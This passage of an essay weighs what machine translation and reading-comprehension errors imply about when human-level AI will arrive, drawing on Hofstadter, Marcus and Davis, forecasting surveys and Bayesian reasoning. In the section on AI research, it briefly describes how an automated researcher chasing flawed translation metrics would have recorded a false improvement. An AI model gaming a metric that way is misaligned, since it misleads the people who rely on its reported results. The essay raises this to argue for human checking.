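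The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics and programming. In the December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on a forecasting panel expected a score of 14% on a hard programming test in 2026. Todd's own forecast of 23% was well above average, but by his figures the best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for that year's benchmarks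 in one survey were mostly about right. That survey covered only one year and drew people who follow AI closely, so it doesn't contradict Todd's finding about the public and superforecasters.

Language fits Todd's pattern only in part. The 2022 respondents expected the question-answering milestone far too late and the translation milestone about three years too late. Alexander counted nine milestones of all kinds that AI had reached earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none that it had reached later. But the 2016 respondents were nearly right about translation, which makes translation quite unlike the Millennium Prize problems. A likely reason is that translation was already improving steadily in 2016 and yearly tests measured the progress, so the respondents had a trend to extend. Nobody had a comparable trend for solving open problems in mathematics.

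Some claims about language instead overstated what machines could do, such as Microsoft's announcement of parity in translation and Alibaba's claim about reading comprehension, both from 2018. The machines had improved quickly, but the companies had tested them on something easier than the ability they named. Scoring Marcus's novel task with questions about famous plots could repeat the mistake.

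## What the remaining errors imply about the arrival of human-level AI

Sceptics and enthusiasts cite the same mistranslations to support opposite conclusions about when human-level AI will arrive. An error shows only that a system failed on a particular text, so any conclusion about dates depends on further assumptions, and the two sides disagree about those assumptions.

### A missing ingredient

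Many sceptics treat errors as symptoms. Their argument runs:

1. Systems make mistakes that nobody who understood the text would make.
2. They make them because they lack something that human readers have, such as common sense or a mental model of the situation.
3. More data and bigger networks of the same kind won't supply it.
4. Human-level AI needs it.

If all four are true, human-level AI has to wait until somebody works out how to build the missing part.

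Douglas Hofstadter made this case in *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, a January 2018 essay for The Atlantic. He gave Google Translate a remark about a couple who own two of everything, including his car and her car, and his towels and her towels. French possessives agree with the thing owned, so *sa voiture* can mean either "his car" or "her car". The program wrote *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which loses the distinction between the owners. Hofstadter's own version, *sa voiture à elle et sa voiture à lui*, makes the owners clear, but when he had the program translate his French back into English, it made every owner male. It also mistranslated a passage from a Chinese memoir, describing a man who supervised graduate students as a graduate student.

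Hofstadter concluded that Google Translate manipulated words without having any ideas behind them. A friend suggested that a database a million or a billion times larger might fix this. Hofstadter disagreed, because the statistics would still relate words only to other words. He thought a machine could in principle translate novels and jokes, but only once it had ideas, emotions and experiences like a person's, which he considered "extremely far away". *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), a critical blog post published three days later, agreed that Google Translate usually fell short of good human translators.

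Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis applied the argument to reading in *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, a chapter of their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*. Their main example comes from a children's novel in which a boy called Almanzo asks Mr. Thompson whether he has lost a pocketbook (a wallet), and Mr. Thompson slaps a hand to his pocket. To explain the slap, a reader has to know several things that aren't in the story, including that people keep wallets in pockets, can lose things without noticing, and hurry to check when something valuable may be gone. In November 2018 Marcus and Davis put four simple questions about the passage to a leading public system. It answered two correctly, gave "counted the money" as the contents of the wallet, and named Mr. Thompson as the person who found it.

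Marcus and Davis thought that human readers build a cognitive model, a mental record of the people, objects and events in a story, and that Google Translate did not. They considered translation unusually well suited to statistical learning, because large collections of translated text exist and the words of the two languages mostly correspond, so they did not consider good translation strong evidence that a machine could read.

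Their view led to some testable predictions. They gave the Winograd schema "Elsie tried to reach her aunt on the phone, but she didn't answer" as an example of a problem deep learning couldn't begin to solve. Before the end of 2019, the year the book came out, systems passed 90% on the standard set of such sentences. That test turned out to have flaws, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of almost 80% on SagaScale's questions about whole novels is harder to dismiss.

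The evidence so far has therefore gone against the premise that more data and bigger networks wouldn't help. Marcus and Davis can reasonably reply that today's systems aren't merely larger. Many write out working text before answering, and some can search the web or run a program. Marcus and Davis had recommended combining learned networks with traditional computation, such as making a list of restaurants and crossing out every McDonald's, and a model that runs a program does this. But if earlier systems lacked only this combination, developers added it within a few years, so its absence in 2019 was a poor reason to expect human-level AI to take a long time.

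The argument could still hold in a weaker form, in which systems have the ingredient but use it unreliably. GPT-5.6 Sol has certainly learned that only men can hold a men's world record, yet its Czech translation described two nurses who share such a record as women. Marcus and Davis would probably say that a reader with a model of the situation couldn't make this mistake. But the system may have represented the situation and still defaulted to the usual Czech word for nurses, which is feminine.

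Marcus and Davis's own method could help distinguish between these explanations. In 2018 Google Translate rendered "The electrician whom we called to fix the telephone works on Sundays" with *fonctionne*, the verb for a machine that works, instead of *travaille*. By March 2019 the program got the sentence right, but the mistake came back when Marcus and Davis removed the full stop or changed "electrician" to "engineer". Researchers could do the same with the nurses, swapping in other jobs and other records and counting how often the gender comes out right. If trivial changes kept bringing the errors back in successive models, that would be much stronger evidence for a missing ingredient than any single error.

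### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter once expected AI to need hundreds of years to rival people, but by 2023 he no longer thought this was far away. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes part of a podcast interview in which he described his core beliefs as "collapsing". He had watched computers beat the best players at chess and Go, get steadily better at translation, and start to answer difficult questions and write poetry. Asked how soon AI would eclipse people, he said that part of him guessed five years, part of him 20, and part of him had no idea.

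In the same interview he said that the systems still made too many mistakes to be called more intelligent than people. In a July 2023 essay that Language Log's *Is there no / any longer a reason / need to learn* quotes at length, he wrote that AI translators often still made egregious blunders and produced "slick but soulless text". In 2018 he had taken such blunders as a sign that human-level AI was remote. Five years later he still saw plenty of them but expected human-level AI much sooner, because he now gave more weight to how fast the systems were improving than to their mistakes.

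Hofstadter has also kept part of his old view. In a letter reprinted in Marcus's *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, he told a correspondent that chatbots' talk about their own consciousness sounded empty to him. He thinks being an "I" involves having experiences in the physical world. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him warning against treating systems whose only access to the world is through text as perfectly reliable authorities on it.

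Hofstadter's most recent position is more divided. Norton's *Strange Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals* quotes from a paper Hofstadter published in May 2026. He now holds that words have meaning when they behave like the things they stand for, and that language models' words do so to a limited degree. In one of his examples, a model sensibly explained how to stack a book, a laptop, nine eggs, a bottle and a nail, but then added that the sharp tip of the upright nail would keep it from rolling off, which makes no sense. The complexity scientist Melanie Mitchell, his former student, got another model to suggest balancing a full glass of water on a marshmallow. Such mistakes revive his doubt that the models have any concepts, and he admits that the doubt is a relief. He still suspects that a machine with a genuine self could exist "perhaps even by 2033".

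That date is for selfhood, not human-level ability, and one man's change of mind is weak evidence about either. His reason for changing it is more useful. He changed his mind because he had wrongly assumed that the mistakes he collected in 2018 would last, not because anyone had shown him that they were harmless.

### A shrinking remainder

People who expect human-level AI soon often argue that errors on language tasks have fallen year after year, and that the methods that reduced them also improve other abilities. If the trend continues, they say, systems will soon match people at nearly everything, and the remaining mistranslations are just errors that haven't been eliminated yet. Translated's 2022 announcement about the "singularity" was a crude version of this argument. Scott Alexander, in posts collected on a wiki page titled *Douglas Hofstadter*, uses a more careful version against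 Marcus, pointing out that failures in today's systems may not last.

The history of reading tests supports him, since someone who had bet against systems on each new test would have lost repeatedly.

Whether progress in translation is evidence of progress in other abilities depends on what kind of system is improving. Microsoft's 2018 Chinese-English system could only translate, so its progress was no reason to expect machines that write software. The best machine translators are now general-purpose models. On the Last Translation Benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than Google's specialised translation model. Translation now improves partly because general models improve, so better translation is some evidence of general progress.

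Progress in translation adds little evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, because anyone can measure general progress directly by testing the same models on programming, science or office work. A falling error rate also doesn't show where it will stop falling. Bar-Hillel warned in 1960 that the last fifth of the work would take far more effort than the rest, and a test on which most scores are already near the maximum can't show whether he was right about the work that remains.

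### Rare errors and human-level reliability

A third group accepts that average quality has reached human level on many texts but still expects human-level AI to take a long time. They argue that much human work depends on almost never making a serious mistake, or on knowing when to ask for help. Systems rarely make serious mistakes, but they make them more often than a competent person does, and rare errors are hard to remove because they are hard to find. Reliability could therefore reach human level years after average quality does.

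As a hypothetical example, if a competent translator made a serious error in one paragraph in 2,000 and a machine translation system did so in one in 200, their average scores would hardly differ, even though the system would make serious errors ten times as often.

How long the system would take to catch up depends on how fast its rate of serious errors falls:

years needed = ln(10) / −ln(1 − d),

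where d is the share of serious errors that disappears each year. If half of them disappear every year, the system catches up in 3.3 years. If a fifth do, it takes 10.3. Nobody has published a reliable figure for d, for the competent translator's error rate or for the system's. So the argument gives a good reason to expect a delay, but no way to tell a short one from a long one.

Those who expect human-level AI soon can answer that machine output should be compared with human work as people actually do it, including second readers and proofreading. Systems are cheap enough to run several times and to check one another's work. This would help most with random slips, since different models often make the same mistakes on hard passages. Customers can also accept some errors in return for speed, as they already do with product listings.

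An AI system can change the world before it becomes reliable. Alexander thinks much of the worry about AI risk comes from the prospect of systems that are extremely capable but still unpredictable. On that view, a strange mistake in an otherwise excellent translation is a reason for caution, but not a reason to expect powerful AI to arrive late.

### Abilities that arrive unevenly

According to Benjamin Todd, AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems and hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. The Last Translation Benchmark, released the month before, included two male nurses whom three leading systems mistranslated as women. Anyone who could solve a Millennium Prize problem and knew Czech well would have got the nurses right after a moment's thought.

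The comparison is slightly unfair, since the systems behind the hardest proofs may be stronger than the ones that contributors tested on the nurses. Still, it illustrates the argument from unevenness. People's abilities tend to come together, so a basic mistake in one area lowers our opinion of a person's abilities elsewhere. AI systems acquire abilities in a different order and combination, so we can infer little from a weakness in translation about how soon they will match people at other things.

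Alexander gives the early example of Hofstadter, who predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat a grandmaster at chess would also be able to find chess boring and prefer to write poetry. Deep Blue later beat the world champion but couldn't play checkers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a similar surprise in *LLMs and self-referentiality*. Many readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, including him, concluded that the secret of intelligence would have a lot to do with self-reference, but developers then built language models without designing self-reference into them.

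People who answer sceptics by arguing that a bad translation is little evidence about a system's mathematical ability sometimes forget that the same reasoning applies to successes. A good proof is also little evidence that a system can translate, nurse or run a shop. Deep Blue's skill at chess was no sign that a system able to both play chess and write poetry was about to appear.

Sceptics also have a stronger reply: some weaknesses may have a common cause. A system that overlooks an implied fact in a Czech sentence might overlook one in a contract, a patient's history or the design of an experiment. The best models still missed many of the hard cases in the test of legal citations, where the problem was also easy to overlook. If the same models tend to fail on all these tasks, and improve on all of them together, then a mistranslation is an easily obtained example of a general defect. Researchers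 could check this by comparing models' scores on hidden difficulties in different fields, after allowing for their general ability. Without such a comparison, neither side knows how far a weakness extends.

### Why answers that a program can check come sooner

Part of the unevenness probably comes from how easily a computer can check the work. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language in which a program verifies that every step follows from earlier ones. It then no longer matters how many wrong attempts came first. If a model has only a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

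1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%,

and the checker picks out the one that works. Developers can also use the checker in training, by rewarding a model for every proof that passes, millions of times over, without paying a mathematician to read any of them.

Translation has no such checker. A set of 500 drafts of a difficult sentence may well include a perfect one, but someone has to identify it. Automatic metrics are barely better than chance at choosing between fairly good translations, and optimising for them can make translations worse, as when Kanojia and colleagues' metrics scored fluent Russian above the required Kazakh.

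Translating the result back into the original language, which Hofstadter did to expose Google Translate's failings, can't automatically catch every error. It misses the one about the nurses because the Czech *sestry* translates back into English as "nurses", which reproduces the original sentence exactly.

Written rules, like those in the Last Translation Benchmark, are the closest thing translation has to a proof checker. Models that wrote their own rules gained little from them, so the rules work only on passages where a person has already identified what is likely to cause a mistranslation.

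Similarly, a proof checker can establish that a proof is valid for the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. If she wants to know whether some positive whole number has a certain property, and the formal version leaves out "positive", zero may have the property, and the checker will then accept a proof that uses zero and doesn't answer her question. Turning ordinary language into a formal statement is a translation, and a person usually has to judge whether it is faithful.

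Aaronson wrote in September 2026 that AI now beats most people at tasks defined well enough for someone to judge the result. But ease of checking probably doesn't fully explain why AI has recently improved more at mathematics than at translation. Mathematics is also a prestigious target, and companies have put a great deal of effort into it. Translation was already close to professional quality before the surge in mathematics, so it had less room for dramatic gains.

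### AI research by systems that mistranslate

AI systems could speed up AI research while still making the errors described here, because much of that research is easy to check. Running a program shows whether it crashes, and testing a changed network on held-out data shows whether its error fell. A failed experiment usually wastes computing time rather than harming a patient. Papers and code are mostly in English or programming languages, so a weakness in Hausa would hardly affect the work. Researchers could also use the faster progress to fix the translation errors.

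The overall gain is limited by the work that doesn't speed up. If a share s of researchers' time goes to tasks that AI makes k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s / k).

With s = 0.8 and k = 10, this is about 3.6. With s = 0.5, it is only 1.8, and no value of k could raise it above 2. Both values of s are illustrations, and people disagree mainly about the true one. Those who expect fast progress think AI will take over nearly every part of the work. Their opponents think choosing good questions and interpreting odd results make up a large share of the work and will be hard to automate.

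The second group can point to the metrics that favoured Russian over Kazakh. An automated researcher trying only to raise those scores would have recorded an improvement. A person found the fault by asking whether the score still measured the right thing, a question similar to those that systems miss in translation. So the errors are weak evidence against AI speeding up the routine parts of research, and somewhat stronger evidence against it doing all of it unsupervised.

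### How far an error should move a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change an estimate. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that human-level AI will arrive within some period, and call this outcome "near". They then learn that leading systems match professionals on average but still mistranslate some simple sentences. They judge that this pattern would have a probability of 0.6 if human-level AI is near and 0.8 if it isn't. The new estimate is

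P(near | errors) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 43%.

Suppose there are 100 possible worlds. Human-level AI is near in 50 of them, and machine translation and reading comprehension systems still make errors in 30 of those. It isn't near in the other 50, and the systems still make errors in 40 of those. Human-level AI is therefore near in 30 of the 70 worlds with errors.

The figures here are illustrative. The result depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, as the table shows for the same 50% starting point.

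| Chance of the errors if human-level AI is near | Chance if it isn't | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 43% |
| 78% | 80% | 49% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% |

The probabilities in the middle row are nearly equal, so on those figures even embarrassing errors are weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. People who think abilities arrive unevenly will choose figures like these, because a system close to matching people at most things could easily still make errors like the one with the Czech nurses. Those who believe current systems are missing an ingredient will choose figures closer to the bottom row. Much of the dispute about mistranslations is over which row is right.

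Contributors to the Last Translation Benchmark searched for passages that leading systems mistranslate. Determined people could probably find some whether human-level AI was two years away or 50, so the existence of such passages hardly changes estimates of when it will arrive. The rate of serious errors in randomly chosen documents would be more informative, especially when compared with the rate for professional translators on the same documents. It would also help to know whether particular errors persist through several generations of models, and whether the models that make fewer of them do better at unrelated work.

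Errors that share a cause should count as roughly one piece of evidence. In the first row of the table, each independent observation multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. One observation therefore lowers the estimate from 50% to about 43%, and ten would lower it to about 5%, since 0.75¹⁰ is about 0.056. But ten mistranslated idioms probably have one cause, and if they do, the estimate should stay near 43%.

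The errors are only part of the evidence. Suppose rapid improvement on language tasks has a probability of 0.7 if human-level AI is near and 0.5 if it isn't. Observing that improvement multiplies the odds that human-level AI is near by 1.4. If the two observations are independent, the combined odds are 0.75 × 1.4 = 1.05, which brings the estimate back to 51%. Hofstadter changed his mind in roughly this way, though probably without using numbers.

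### Matching people at what?

The ratio also depends on the definition of human-level AI. The researcher surveys define it as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Under that definition, one simple sentence that a competent translator gets right and every machine gets wrong proves that human-level AI hasn't arrived. The error is much weaker evidence about when it will arrive, because that depends on the last ability machines gain, which may well be some kind of physical work unrelated to language.

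The length of the period also matters. If machines were going to surpass people at everything within a year, it would be surprising that they still fail on Hausa weather reports, and the bottom row of the table would be reasonable. If the period is 20 years, there is plenty of time to fix such failures, and the middle row is better.

Defining human-level AI by its ability to do most paid work changes how much these errors matter. Few people translate for a living, but most office jobs involve reading messages, instructions or contracts. Suppose a task takes a person ten minutes, and checking a machine's version takes two. An employer can save 80% of the time even though the machine isn't reliable enough to work alone. People who count that as matching humans will expect human-level AI sooner than people who require the machine to work without a checker, for whom rare but serious errors are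 the most important evidence.

Translation errors matter least if human-level AI means matching people at research. The relevant evidence is whether systems can choose problems, design experiments and notice misleading results. A mistranslated idiom is evidence about those abilities only if the weakness that caused it also impairs them.

Some people define human-level AI in a way that current systems already meet. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises an argument that we should judge machines as we judge one another, by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and not hold them to a higher standard. On this view no single test is decisive, and mistranslations can't show that a system lacks general intelligence, since every human translator makes mistakes. A sceptic can accept this standard and still object that the systems make errors no competent person would.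 Defenders can reply that people also fail at tasks that are easy for machines, such as reading a million words in a minute.

Others would rather drop the comparison with humans. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from a Cambridge research centre, describes an article in Science in which Umang Bhatt and colleagues argue that evaluators should stop asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a human. A hospital deciding whether to use machine translation for its leaflets already works this way. It needs to know how often the system gets a dose wrong and who will catch the mistake, not when human-level AI will arrive.
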